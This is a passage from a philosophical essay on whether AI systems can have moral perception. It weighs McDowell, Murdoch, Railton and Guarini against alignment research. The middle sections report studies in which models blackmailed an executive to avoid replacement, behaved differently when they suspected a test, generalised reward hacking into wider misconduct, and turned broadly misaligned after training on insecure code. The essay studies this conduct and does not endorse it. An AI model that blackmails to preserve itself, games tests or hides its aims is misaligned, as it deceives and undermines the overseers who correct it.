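The idea of clouding leads to a more testable prediction. If a competing goal clouds a network's representation, the network should also do worse on questions unrelated to helping. A program whose goal is to empty its queue should be worse than one whose goal is people's welfare at judging how bad a burn is, or what the colleague can't do with that hand. This could well be true of small networks, since their training does little to teach distinctions that their goal doesn't require. It is less likely to be true of a language model that learned about burns from millions of pages before anyone trained it to pursue a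 goal. Even where the prediction holds, the cause might be the network's training history, whereas McDowell attributes clouding to a desire that is active at the time.

A third version compares two programs that both help. In one, the complaint still influences the decision but is outweighed. In the other, it stops having any influence as soon as someone is hurt, which is the pattern of silencing. A researcher can measure silencing by varying the complaint while holding the injury fixed, and can check whether the complaint's influence disappears early, while the network is still representing the situation, or only at the final decision. The early case is closer to what McDowell describes. A Humean could still call the whole pattern a desire with conditions attached.

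The most informative experiment would train a network only to describe situations well, including who is hurt, how badly, and what they need, and never reward it for helping. On the Humean view, its conduct need not improve. If McDowell is right and the training produces the virtuous person's perception, its conduct should improve. If its conduct doesn't improve, he can say that the network learned only to comprehend that perception. To rule this out, he would have to say in advance which descriptive abilities are enough for having the perception. His reply can therefore be stated for a network without becoming true by definition, but every such version is narrower than his own claim, and the evidence could easily go against it.

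### Training for virtue instead of a goal

In 2026, several writers proposed training AI systems to have virtues instead of goals or rules. If McDowell is right, such training would have to improve seeing what matters and caring about it together.

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues that rational people don't direct their actions at final goals. They take part in practices such as mathematics or friendship, and try to do them well. The essay's formula is "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about kindness wants more kindness in the future but will use only kind means to get it. In symbols, the agent scores an action a by

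U(a) = u₁(x(a)) + u₂(E[X | a])

where x(a) is how kind the action is and X is the total kindness of the agent's later actions. Both terms have an upper limit, and the limit on u₂ is tighter. Suppose the first can contribute between 0 and 10 points and the second between 0 and 3. An unkind act that costs 6 points now can never pay for itself, however much kindness it would bring about later. An act that costs 1 point now and adds 2 to the second term is acceptable.

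Written this way, the proposal keeps Hume's division. The rating x corresponds to seeing what matters, and u₁ and u₂ correspond to caring about it. Another agent could use the same rating with a minus sign in front of it. The link to McDowell comes from the essay's conditions for training. The rating has to capture something natural enough that rewarding a model for some kind acts makes it kinder in new cases. The trained model should then provide the basis for a new rating that human experts judge to be closer to what kindness is, and developers should be able to repeat the process. If that worked, practising kindness would improve the perception of it. Whether it would work is an empirical question, and the essay reports no experiment that tests it.

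A reader who commented on Grietzer's *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Virtue*, a second posting of the same essay, objected that it doesn't address what a machine's nature is. If a machine's nature is to optimise, following the formula would mean optimising optimisation optimally. If machines have excellences of their own, the essay needs to give a reason to expect these to match human virtues. The reader also thought that imposing human virtues from outside breaks the essay's own rule against judging a practice by external standards. If the imposition only partly succeeds, the result might resemble Aristotle's self-controlled person, who behaves well despite continuing desires to do otherwise.

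*Aligning to Virtues* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, argues more simply that a system following the rule "never lie" can still mislead people, while one with the virtue of honesty tries to make sure they understand it correctly. The virtue requires more perception than the rule does, since the system has to notice how people interpret its words.

Several commenters doubted that training could make a system care. One argued that virtues have to be chosen. On this view, a system that understands its situation will notice someone trying to install a virtue in it and will resist if it has integrity, while the virtue will mean nothing to a system without integrity. Another argued that anyone able to make a system hold these virtues robustly could probably make it value what humans value directly, so the virtues are unnecessary. When someone replied that we know roughly how to raise virtuous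 people, the same commenter answered that people are born with much of the machinery for virtue and AI systems are not. This returns to the Humean point, since a good upbringing may work by shaping concerns that a child already has.

The same commenter argued that an agent that wants to be virtuous has a motive to redescribe its situation until the convenient act looks virtuous. For example, it might decide that attacking an opponent is just because he broke his word. An agent that cares only about results, the commenter argued, has less reason to do this, because it gets worse results if it misjudges the situation. Murdoch would recognise the danger, since M's picture of D also suited M. In such cases, caring more about virtue makes perception worse.

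*IVAIS Outer and Inner Alignment* makes a related proposal, which relies on language models already having at least a thin concept of virtue, honesty and compassion. This helps specify the target, but it doesn't show that a model with the concept will act on it.

### Models that name the problem and go ahead

If a network can recognise an ethical problem without caring about it, we should find models that recognise such problems and still act wrongly. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of ChatGPT, which says that one shouldn't encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encourages them. But someone who asks ChatGPT about psychosis has already named the problem. In a long conversation with a distressed user, nobody names it,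 so the model may not have noticed what was happening.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) makes that explanation less plausible. The experiment put 16 leading models in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is about to have it replaced and that he is having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, and then sent the threat. Instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

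The researchers acknowledged that the scenarios were contrived. The scenarios left the model few good ways to avoid being replaced and put the useful secret right next to the threat of replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often in runs where its output described the situation as real (55.1%) than in runs where its output described it as a test (6.5%). This suggests that the behaviour wasn't just a response to being tested, though a model's statements are not conclusive evidence of what it believes.

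Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, reported much better behavior in tests of this kind. However, the model's output sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested, and it behaved worse in some tests when researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to being tested.

On Blum's account, a model that calls blackmail unethical and then sends the threat has perceived and judged correctly but failed to act on its judgment. McDowell would find fault with the reasoning itself, because a model that weighs the wrongness of blackmail against its own replacement still treats its replacement as a reason for blackmail, which a virtuous agent in that position would not. Both accounts assume that the written reasoning reflects what drove the behaviour. But the model may have been writing what a cornered character in a thriller would write, including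 the moment of conscience. In that case, the word "unethical" shows only that the concept was available to the model, not that the model cared about it or overrode it.

### When narrow training spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a stranger separation. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The examples said nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards, in about 20% of its answers to a chosen set of questions, the model praised Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original model did none of this. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the same flawed code but had the user ask for it for a security class, so the effect depended on what writing the code implied about the assistant rather than on the flaws themselves.

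*If Anyone Builds It* counts the result as mildly good news, since if bad conduct spreads from one area to others, good conduct might too. It then gives two reasons for doubt, one on each side of Hume's division. First, whatever a model has learned as "goodness" may be a poor copy. Llama 2 refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that it was unethical, which is a mistake about what matters. Second, a model can have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it, or be motivated by it in one role but not another.

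Two groups then studied the internal activations of such models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after the narrow training. One feature that had become more active normally responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. Steering an ordinary model towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced them. Training on a few hundred examples of good conduct also largely restored the model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that removing a single direction from a smaller model's activations greatly reduced its bad answers. Removing the same direction also reduced bad answers in models that had learned their bad conduct from different data.

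Most of this evidence suggests a change in something like motivation. A model that had lost its concept of harm would give harmful advice only at random, whereas these models seem to choose it. A lost concept would also be unlikely to return after a few hundred examples. The simplest reading is that the model still represents what is harmful and now plays a character who favours it.

But a callous person differs from a kind one partly in what he notices. If the narrow training made the model more like a callous person, it may have changed which facts stand out as well as how the model responds to them. Researchers could check this by training probes for danger or distress on the original model and applying them after the narrow training. If the probes work as well as before, the model still represents the same facts but uses them differently. If the signal has faded, that would be a literal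 counterpart to the clouding McDowell describes.

A later experiment at Anthropic fits neither description easily. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) describes models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and went on to misbehave in many other ways. When the training prompt included a statement that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the models still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct didn't appear. The rewarded behaviour and the facts about the task were the same in both cases, but the models learned the behaviour as cheating in one and as something permitted in the other. Murdoch thought that how a person describes what she is doing is already part of her moral life, and here the description made a large difference to the models' wider behaviour.

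## The view that a learned representation is not moral perception

The explanations so far assume that a network can see what matters, or could at least learn to. On the view that a learned representation is not moral perception, a direction for "hurt" in the office program is a more elaborate version of the current in a smoke alarm. That current carries information about smoke and sets off a siren, but nobody thinks the alarm sees that people are in danger. Arguments for this view can appeal to what moral perception involves, what it takes to grasp a moral concept, or how anything comes to have a meaning.

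### Care, self-correction and a history of concern

When M changes her mind about D, she suspects that jealousy has shaped her view and wants to be fair, so she is doing more than reclassifying D. *Morality in AI* (Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak, 2025) quotes a passage in which Murdoch lists motives M might have for looking again, including a sense of justice, an attempt to love D, and love for her son. Murdoch also thought that moral learning involves "active reassessing and redefining" and that a person's own history shapes it. What M means by "vulgar" depends partly on what she has used the word for and whether she has ever had to take it back. Blum's Joan has a history too, and the standing woman's discomfort presumably stands out to her because she is used to caring how strangers are doing.

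A direction for "hurt" lacks the background that a person brings to moral perception. It becomes active when the input describes an injury because training adjusted the weights until it did. If it doesn't become active for burns, someone outside the network has to find and correct the mistake.

Put this way, the argument compares a representation inside the program with Joan as a whole person. Joan herself cares about the woman, but no pattern of activity in her brain does. The fair comparison is between Joan and the whole program, which can have some of the three ingredients without the others.

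History seems the least important. Suppose an exact copy of Joan came into existence this morning, with all her habits and apparent memories. The copy would notice the woman's discomfort at once, and her lack of a past would be an odd reason to deny that she saw it. A history explains how people come to see well, but it's less clear that seeing requires one.

Self-correction is a more important difference between M and a network. Training corrects a network from outside, and a language model usually revises its own draft because of a prompt or earlier training. M began to doubt herself although her behaviour was faultless and nobody had complained. Developers could build a system that checks its own judgements for likely bias, which would narrow the difference but might not remove it.

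That leaves care, which a program whose only goal is an empty queue does not have. A program that gave people's needs weight for their own sake would have something that functions partly as care does, and whether that is enough depends on whether care has to involve feeling. Blum also supports this view less certainly than Murdoch does, since his account allows someone to see another person's discomfort and do nothing about it.

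Groff and Symons (2023) argue that Aristotle's notion of full moral virtue resists a straightforwardly algorithmic treatment. They allow that other moral theories could support a similar point. A theory based on sentiment might, for example, if qualitative experience turned out to be essential to it and machines couldn't have any. Different moral theories presuppose different kinds of agent, so someone who thinks morality consists in producing good outcomes will find this argument much weaker than an Aristotelian will.

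### Sharing the outlook

The second argument concerns what philosophers call thick concepts, such as tact and cruelty, which describe and evaluate at once. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, describes the non-cognitivist view that such a concept has separable descriptive and evaluative parts, so that someone could master the description without evaluating anything. If that view is right, a network could learn from examples which remarks are tactless without disapproving of them.

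As Croom explains, McDowell used Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules to attack this view. On McDowell's side of the dispute, the concern that gives a thick concept its point is what unites its applications. Telling a friend his soup is too salty may be tactless in front of his guests and helpful the day before, and people who understand why anyone would mind can see the difference. McDowell opens *Virtue and Reason* with the thought that the point of instilling a moral outlook presumably lies in a concern with how people live, and a list of tactless remarks doesn't contain that concern.

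On one version of the argument, someone who doesn't share the outlook behind a moral concept will sooner or later misapply it to a new case. The philosopher Paul Churchland held the opposite view, that both people and networks acquire moral concepts by learning from examples. Experiments could in principle show which view is right.

The other version of the objection would apply even to a network that never made a mistake. A visitor from a very different society might wear an earpiece through which a local tells him whether each remark is tactless. He would apply the word perfectly without having any idea why anybody minds. He would still clearly lack the ability to explain what was wrong with a remark, to judge when honesty is worth some tactlessness, or to object that what his hosts call tact has turned into servility.

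But researchers can test for all of these abilities. Language models can already produce plausible written explanations and objections of this kind. A defender of the argument can answer that these are borrowed from people who do share the outlook, as the visitor's verdicts are. If the defender would give this answer whatever a model could do, no performance counts as evidence that a model grasps a concept, and the argument no longer has any implications for how networks will behave.

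Requiring an observer to share the outlook is also too strong. A historian of religion can work out what a seventeenth-century congregation would have considered blasphemous, even in cases it never faced, without thinking that any of it was wrong. McDowell allows for this, since he accepts that an observer might comprehend an outlook without sharing it. Still, the historian has an outlook of her own and knows what it is like when someone insults something she holds dear. The argument is more persuasive if it is limited to the claim that one can't comprehend an outlook without having some concerns to start from. That would exclude a network with no concerns at all, but would leave open whether any given network has none.

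### Meaning and inner components

The third argument comes from iVAIS, a project that aims to build an "ideally virtuous AI system". It also relies on Wittgenstein, but on his view that the meaning of words depends on how people use them in shared activities. Nobody could discover that a piece of carved wood is a bishop by examining the wood, because its role in chess makes it a bishop. Similarly, a direction in a network's activations has no intrinsic property that makes it about injuries.

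Mizumoto, Karekar and colleagues, in *Conceptual Limitations of Current AI Safety Approaches and Virtue Ethics*, use this view against mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand networks from their internal workings. They cite Wittgenstein's remark that even God, looking into our minds, could not have seen there whom we were speaking of, and his claim that "an 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria". They argue that an observer could learn what someone is thinking from their brain only by connecting that person's particular wiring with what the person reports or what is going on around them, and that even then someone who knew the person well would predict them better. They conclude that even if every mechanism in a language model were transparent, running the model would still be the most efficient way to predict its output, and that expecting reliable control from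 intervening inside it is a conceptual confusion.

The point about meaning is a good one, but interpretability researchers don't examine components in isolation. A probe for "hurt" depends on examples that people have labelled, and researchers learn from steering a network by observing what it then does. The labels and the behaviour are outward criteria. So the argument rules out inferring moral understanding from the weights alone, which few people attempt, but not interpreting a component by its connections to the world. There is still reason for caution, because the labels come from the researchers' practice. A successful probe shows that the network distinguishes the cases we call "hurt", but not that the distinction plays the same part in its workings as it does in our lives.

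The claim about prediction doesn't follow from the claim about meaning. Knowing someone well is a poor guide to what they will do if they behave differently when observed. Someone who relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ordinary test behaviour would have missed what researchers found by suppressing the model's representations of being tested.

The project's aims are also hard to reconcile with its argument. Mizumoto and colleagues want virtue to be a model's "deep character" because they worry that a model could behave well while hiding bad intentions. *iVAIS*, the project's post on outer and inner alignment, counts hidden aims such as seeking power as evidence that the model has not acquired the intended character. If inner states need outward criteria, these hidden aims must eventually show in what the model does. That view is possible, but the aims may first show in the very behavior that everybody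 wanted to prevent, and until then looking inside the model might be the only way to detect them.

Mizumoto, Udengaard and colleagues (2026) also argue against interpretability in *AI safety requires a shift to character-based, virtue-centered alignment*, but without appealing to meaning as use. They say that understanding a system's mechanisms may not let researchers predict its behaviour in real settings, because the relevant information isn't available in advance. They add that more intelligent systems will be harder to control, and that constant intervention in a morally respectable system would be questionable. These practical and ethical reasons would apply equally if researchers could read meanings directly from activations.

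None of this commits the project to saying that networks lack moral concepts. Mizumoto and colleagues note that language models causally inherited human uses of words, and so have not learned non-human concepts. *Does Anthropic's Constitution Really Capture Virtue Ethics*, another of the project's posts, goes further, claiming that the latest models already have a concept of virtue distinct from moral correctness. The argument from use needs an added premise to support a denial of moral understanding, namely that producing text is not enough to take part in a practice. People who say "sorry" also make amends, and others forgive them or don't. A model that advises users takes part in some human activities but has nothing to lose in them, and philosophers who agree about Wittgenstein could easily disagree about whether that matters.

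### Two things called attention

The word "attention" makes networks sound closer to Murdoch than they are. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, attention is the step that moves information between the pieces of text, or tokens. The network computes three vectors for each token by multiplying its activations by learned matrices: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions:

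aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. Suppose the network is updating "better" in "Is your hand better", and the scaled score q·k/√d is 2 for "hand" and 0 for the other three words, including "better". Then "hand" gets about 71% of the weight and the others about 10% each.

Both kinds of attention select, and Bombaerts and colleagues think this resemblance is worth building on, though they say that one token's "attending" to another has nothing to do with consciousness. The differences are much larger. A transformer computes these weights automatically for every token of every message, whereas M could have avoided the effort of looking at D again. Training adjusted the matrices to improve the network's output, whether or not the result is fair to anyone. Looking again also changes M, while ordinary use leaves the matrices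 unchanged.

Closely noticing the right details wouldn't be enough to make a learned representation moral perception. A transformer that gave great weight to every sign of distress might at best be like Julius King in Iris Murdoch's *A Fairly Honourable Defeat*, who sees people's weaknesses clearly and uses them to manipulate them.

### A proposal to build in loving attention

In a November 2025 paper, Bombaerts and colleagues nevertheless propose bringing Murdoch's "loving attention" into the design of language models. They object that developers mostly add morality afterwards, through feedback and rules, and want morality to affect how a model processes a situation in the first place.

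Their most definite suggestion is a "loving attention vector". It uses embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. One subtracts the embedding of M's old word for D from the embedding of her new one:

LAV(noisy → gay) = embedding("gay") − embedding("noisy")

They do the same for "vulgar" and "refreshingly simple", "undignified" and "spontaneous", and "tiresome juvenile" and "delightfully youthful". The average of the four is a general vector, which they would add to any person's embedding to approximate a more loving view of that person. They say a serious version would probably need a more complex calculation.

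They also suggest changing the queries, keys and values. Small trainable modules called adapters could tune a query involving refugees towards signs of vulnerability or dignity, and special control tokens could make such signs easier to match. A reward model could learn from pairs of responses to the same situation, one self-centred and one loving, and training could penalise morally insensitive output more heavily. Probes could test whether care, fairness and dignity are linearly readable from the embeddings.

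The paper reports no experiment. It describes its contribution as theoretical and its graph of the vectors as fictitious. It mentions a master's thesis in which Delisse tried to shift a model's associations for evaluative words, but does not give the results. It also acknowledges that vector arithmetic may reduce a moral practice to "mere stylistic preference adjustment", and that Murdoch gives little guidance on responding lovingly to a violent dictator.

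The dictator is a serious problem for the general vector. If x and y are the embeddings of two people and v is the vector, then

(x + v) − (y + v) = x − y

so adding v moves everyone the same way and leaves every difference between them as it was. Later layers could respond unequally to the shift, but the shift itself contains nothing about D in particular. M's new view is supposed to be better because she looked at D. The vector starts from the words she ended up with and applies them to people nobody has looked at. (The word "gay" adds a difficulty of its own, since Murdoch meant "cheerful", which is not how most recent text uses it.)

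This objection doesn't apply to adapters and reward models, because they can respond to context. But the people who choose their training examples would have to distinguish fair reinterpretations from merely kind ones. The paper describes the desired change as a move from dismissive to generous framings, and a generous framing can be wrong. For example, a generous reading of the colleague with the burnt hand is that she is coping bravely, which gives others a reason to leave her alone even if she needs help.

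The proposal is still useful as a set of things to try. It recommends comparing models with and without these changes on morally ambiguous cases, to see whether the changes make them more sensitive or only more pleasant. That comparison would be worth making whatever one thinks of the link to Murdoch.

### Railton and functional sensitivity

Someone who only wants safe systems may think these arguments are irrelevant, since what matters to the injured colleague is that somebody comes. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, develops the basis for this reply most fully. Artificial systems increasingly drive vehicles, look after patients and take part in hiring, which are tasks we wouldn't give to a person without ethical sensitivity. He defines that sensitivity, roughly, as a "robust, reliable capacity" to notice the ethically relevant features of a situation, action,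 agent or outcome, and to respond to them appropriately.

This definition doesn't require feelings like ours. Railton compares this to translation, where a system that has never felt nostalgia could still correctly translate "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" and not "Where are the snows of previous years?" A system could likewise simulate people's states of mind without experiencing them. It would need to model those states well from behaviour and give people's goals intrinsic weight when it compares possible actions. Governments and companies are agents without a unified consciousness, yet they can make commitments and hold themselves to norms.

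A system can be an agent of some kind without being a full moral agent. The philosopher Misselhorn grades agents by their intelligence and their independence from outside control. On her view, a chess program is an artificial agent because it picks out the information that matters to the game and decides on that basis, but it is not a moral agent. One could imagine an office program that picks out injuries and responds to them roughly as the chess program does with threatened pieces.

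Railton also hopes that ethical sensitivity will be hard to separate from general intelligence. He points to infants, who need to predict the people around them and so learn to represent other people's goals as different from their own. By their second year, they try to help a stranger struggling with a task, even without encouragement or reward. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist adults' rules that they consider harmful or unfair, and say so. If the same general learning produces both kinds of competence, developers might not have to add ethics to a finished system, and nobody could easily remove it.

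The evidence supports part of this. Prediction gives a learner a strong reason to represent what others want, but the queue-emptying program would have the same reason. Children seem disposed to cooperate from very early on, and Railton relies on that disposition as well as their ability to learn. He grants that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building one. Self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn more than cars that each used it for their own advantage. This gives a group of systems a reason to cooperate, but it gives much less assurance about a single system that people already depend on.

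Anyone who makes the functional reply gives up the claim that the system does what M does, and cannot accommodate the idea that M owed D a fair view even after D's death, when no response was possible. They also concede that a representation isn't enough, because Railton's definition includes responding well and his account of empathy includes giving weight to other people's goals. A successful probe for "hurt" would show only that the system detects hurt. Judges who already understand what matters must still decide what counts as "appropriately" and "ethically relevant" in the definition, so people would still need the outlook even if the system did not.

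The requirement that sensitivity be robust is the functional reply's largest concession to the argument from care. The office program looked fully sensitive as long as everyone who was hurt also complained. Someone who cared about the colleague would have kept wondering about her hand after the obvious signs stopped, and M looked again when nothing required it. If concern and self-doubt keep human sensitivity reliable in unfamiliar cases, a system without them or any equivalent should fail more often in those cases. The argument from care therefore yields a prediction about safety, so defenders of the functional reply can't dismiss it.

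## Whether moral relevance can be learned from examples without a rule

If McDowell is right that no set of principles captures what a virtuous person knows, developers can't write that knowledge into a network as a set of rules. They could still try to teach it by example, showing the network many situations with competent people's verdicts on them. But the network would have to judge new cases, and philosophers disagree about whether the examples have anything in common that would let it do so.

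### Churchland on faces and moral skill

In *Rules*, Paul Churchland argues that rules explain very little of what people know about morality. Chimpanzees have no language in which to state a rule, yet an adult will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant and give the food back. A stroke left one of Churchland's relatives, Aunt Betty, unable to form or understand a sentence, but she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. He also compares moral skill to basketball, where a player who had memorised 10,000 rules couldn't recall the right one quickly enough to use it.

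These are good reasons to doubt that people consult rules while they act, but a rule may still describe what they do. A small child who forms plurals correctly follows a pattern that a grammarian can write down, though the child can't. Aunt Betty is also a weaker example than she seems, because she had presumably heard decades of explanations and reprimands before her stroke.

In Churchland's view, what people have instead of rules is a brain whose connections have been tuned by experience. He illustrates this with a simplified network that recognises emotions in faces. Its first layer has 4,096 units, which together register the pattern of light and dark in a picture. Each of them connects to all 80 units in the second layer, which makes 327,680 connections. Every connection strengthens or weakens the signal it carries, and each second-layer unit adds up what it receives:

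hⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the brightness at point i, wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from that point to unit j, and f turns the total into the unit's activation. The third layer works the same way but has only five units, one each for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and boredom. By then the network has discarded most of the information in the picture and kept what is relevant to emotion, which comes mostly from the mouth and eyebrows.

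The activations of the second layer form a point in an 80-dimensional space. Training adjusts the connections until happy faces land in one region of this space and angry faces in another. A typical happy face lands near the middle of its region, and Churchland calls this typical case a prototype. The network classifies a new face as happy if its point falls in the region for happy faces, even if the face doesn't exactly match any from training.

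Churchland thinks that people learn to recognise evasion, kindness and meanness in much the same way, though their networks have many more layers and the learning takes many years. The same kind of network turns what they perceive into action, and this is how they learn to win trust, head off trouble and apologise. On this account, a person's moral character consists of the strengths of the connections in her neural networks, and improving it means changing those strengths.

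Churchland's example of faces makes it plausible that a learner can acquire a subtle distinction without a stated rule, but it doesn't show whether moral distinctions can be learned this way. The step from faces to morality is an analogy. Much of what identifies a happy face is in the picture, whereas whether a remark is kind may depend on a promise made last year.

### Guarini's case classifier

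The question matters to the dispute between particularists, who play down moral principles, and generalists, who stress them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a cautious particularism on which some moral principles may exist but moral thought doesn't depend on them. Jonathan Dancy, one of the best-known particularists, goes further and rejects all general moral standards. When critics asked how anyone could then learn right from wrong, he suggested that neural networks might supply the answer.

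Marcello Guarini examined this suggestion in a series of papers from 2006 to 2013. His later experiments used the Moral Case Classifier, a network of only 57 units that takes short descriptions as input, such as "Jill kills Jack in self-defence". In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. A description can also include one or more of six motives, such as revenge or making money, and eight consequences, such as saving many innocent lives.

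The network receives a description one phrase at a time through eight input units, which feed 24 hidden units. Another 24 units store a copy of the hidden activations and feed it back to the hidden units when the next phrase arrives, so the network builds up a representation of the whole case. A single output unit then classifies the act. Guarini trained the network with a target output of 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones.

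He trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. Some of the cases resembled a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compared this to pregnancy resulting from rape, since in both cases force has made one life depend on another. Some people accept that you may disconnect yourself, because that only allows the violinist to die, but reject abortion because they regard it as killing.

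Guarini took no side on abortion, but he trained the network to give the verdicts of someone who thinks that killing to be free of an imposed burden is impermissible and that allowing someone to die for the same reason is permissible. The training set included four cases of each kind, labelled accordingly. The test set had 33 more of each, and the network classified all 66 in line with the training labels. So it could extend the verdicts to combinations it hadn't been trained on, without being given a moral rule.

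The training method also mattered. Training sometimes failed altogether when the network received the verdict only at the end of a description. Guarini had much more success when he trained it to classify each case phrase by phrase, so it could learn how an added motive or consequence changed the verdict. A parent might similarly say that hitting is wrong, and then that it's different if someone is attacking you.

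### Whether the network learned principles anyway

Guarini concluded that principles were implicit in the network, although these results might seem to support particularism. He distinguishes total principles from contributory ones. If "killing is wrong" is a total principle, every killing is wrong, whatever else is true of it. If it is a contributory principle, killing always counts against an act, but other considerations may outweigh it. In the version he defends, a consideration always counts in the same direction, but how much it counts can vary. For instance, planning might make a killing during a bank robbery worse, but make killing in a just war less bad by keeping it under control.

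To find out whether each feature counted for or against an act, he tested the network on incomplete descriptions. Given "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, it classified the act as impermissible. He then replaced the action with a meaningless input and gave freedom from an imposed burden as the only consequence, and the network classified the case as permissible. Killing therefore seemed to count against an act and freedom from a burden to count in its favour, with killing counting for more when both were present.

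The hidden layer had a similar structure. Guarini examined it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first direction separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible side. Guarini argues that if killing to escape a burden counted only as an indivisible whole, the regular effects of its parts would be a mystery.

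Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes one case that fell between the two groups. Jill kills Jack to be free of an imposed burden, and is thereby spared nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, but its hidden representation was closer to the permissible cases. He measured closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how spread out a group is:

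D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the case, μ is the average of the group and Σ describes the group's spread in each direction. In one dimension, this is the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation. If a case lies 6 units from the averages of two groups with standard deviations of 3 and 1, its distances from the groups are 2 and 6.

Guarini suggests that a similar mismatch might explain why Thomson's argument persuades some people. They would classify the two cases differently but already sense, without being able to say why, that the cases are alike. In the network, freedom from the burden might outweigh killing in the hidden layer, and the last set of connections might then reverse the balance. The explanation is attractive but depends heavily on the measure. Dividing by the spread makes any case look closer to the more scattered group, so part of the effect could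 come from how varied the permissible cases were. Guarini says he isn't committed to this measure.

The separation in the hidden layer is also less surprising than it looks. The output unit adds up the hidden activations with fixed weights, so if the network classifies the cases correctly, some direction in the hidden layer must separate them. The activations also varied most along this direction, which is a further finding, but it doesn't distinguish moral principles from any other basis for sorting cases into two groups.

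A bigger difficulty is that Guarini chose the verdicts. If his labels treated killing as counting against an act, a network that learned them well would probably do so too. Training it phrase by phrase may have strengthened this tendency, because it taught the network how each added phrase affected the verdict. The experiment therefore shows that a network can extract contributory principles from verdicts that fit them, but not whether a virtuous person's verdicts would fit them.

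Guarini has a more general argument that learning requires such principles. If a feature had no tendency to count one way or the other outside the cases we have already met, he says, we could carry nothing over to new cases and would have to store every verdict separately. This is too quick. Suppose that talking to a grieving friend is right when he wants to talk and wrong when he wants quiet, while staying silent is right when he wants quiet and wrong when he wants to talk. Let a be +1 for talking and −1 for silence, and let b be +1 if he wants to talk and −1 if he wants quiet. The right verdict is

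y = ab

Averaged over the four cases, neither talking nor silence counts for or against the act. A network with a hidden layer can still learn this pattern and apply it to friends who weren't in its training examples. Guarini could reply that doing what the friend wants is what counts in favour of the act. That seems right, but the input doesn't include that feature, so the network has to construct it. Generalising therefore requires some regularity, but each feature in the description need not always count in the same direction.

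*Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996) had already used research on neural networks to argue for a middle position, that moral knowledge is general but doesn't consist of exceptionless rules. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* adds the idea of a "surveyable" standard, one short and simple enough to state and use. Guarini then considers the possibility that features have strong tendencies to count one way, without which nobody could learn morality, but that the list of exceptions is too long for anyone to state. He doesn't claim that this is true of his network or of people. If it were true of people, moral knowledge would need generality, as generalists hold, but nobody could put it into usable principles, as particularists hold.

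### Whether the examples must share a pattern

The thesis of shapelessness underlies this dispute. It is the claim that the things a moral concept applies to share no pattern that anyone could state in non-moral terms. The philosopher Margaret Little gives the example of cruelty. A person can be cruel by teasing someone sensitive, kicking a dog or forgetting to ask a friend to a party, but a spinal tap isn't cruel even though it hurts. According to Little, we can't say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty.

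Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, traces the thesis to a passage in which McDowell discusses the widely accepted principle that two things can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. McDowell argues that this principle doesn't guarantee a non-moral pattern. However many cruel acts we list and describe in non-moral terms, there may be no way to group exactly those acts together in those terms. Someone who had only these descriptions might then be unable to tell which new acts are cruel. McDowell wanted to remove a prejudice against this possibility, not to prove that moral concepts are shapeless.

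Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that nobody could learn moral categories if their members shared no pattern. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) starts from the way our verdicts change with the description of a case. We think an act wrong when we hear that it broke a promise, change our minds when we hear that it was necessary to save a life, and change them back when we hear that many more people died as a result. We also learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that Jackson and his colleagues think the best explanation is that the examples share something we pick up, even if it is very complicated.

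The shared feature can be the possession of at least one of several properties. In Wittgenstein's example, games have no one thing in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson and his colleagues answer that if every game has at least one of the properties F₁, F₂ and F₃, then all games share the property of having F₁ or F₂ or F₃. They add that if right actions had no pattern at the non-moral level, it would be incredible that people applied the word "right" to them so consistently.

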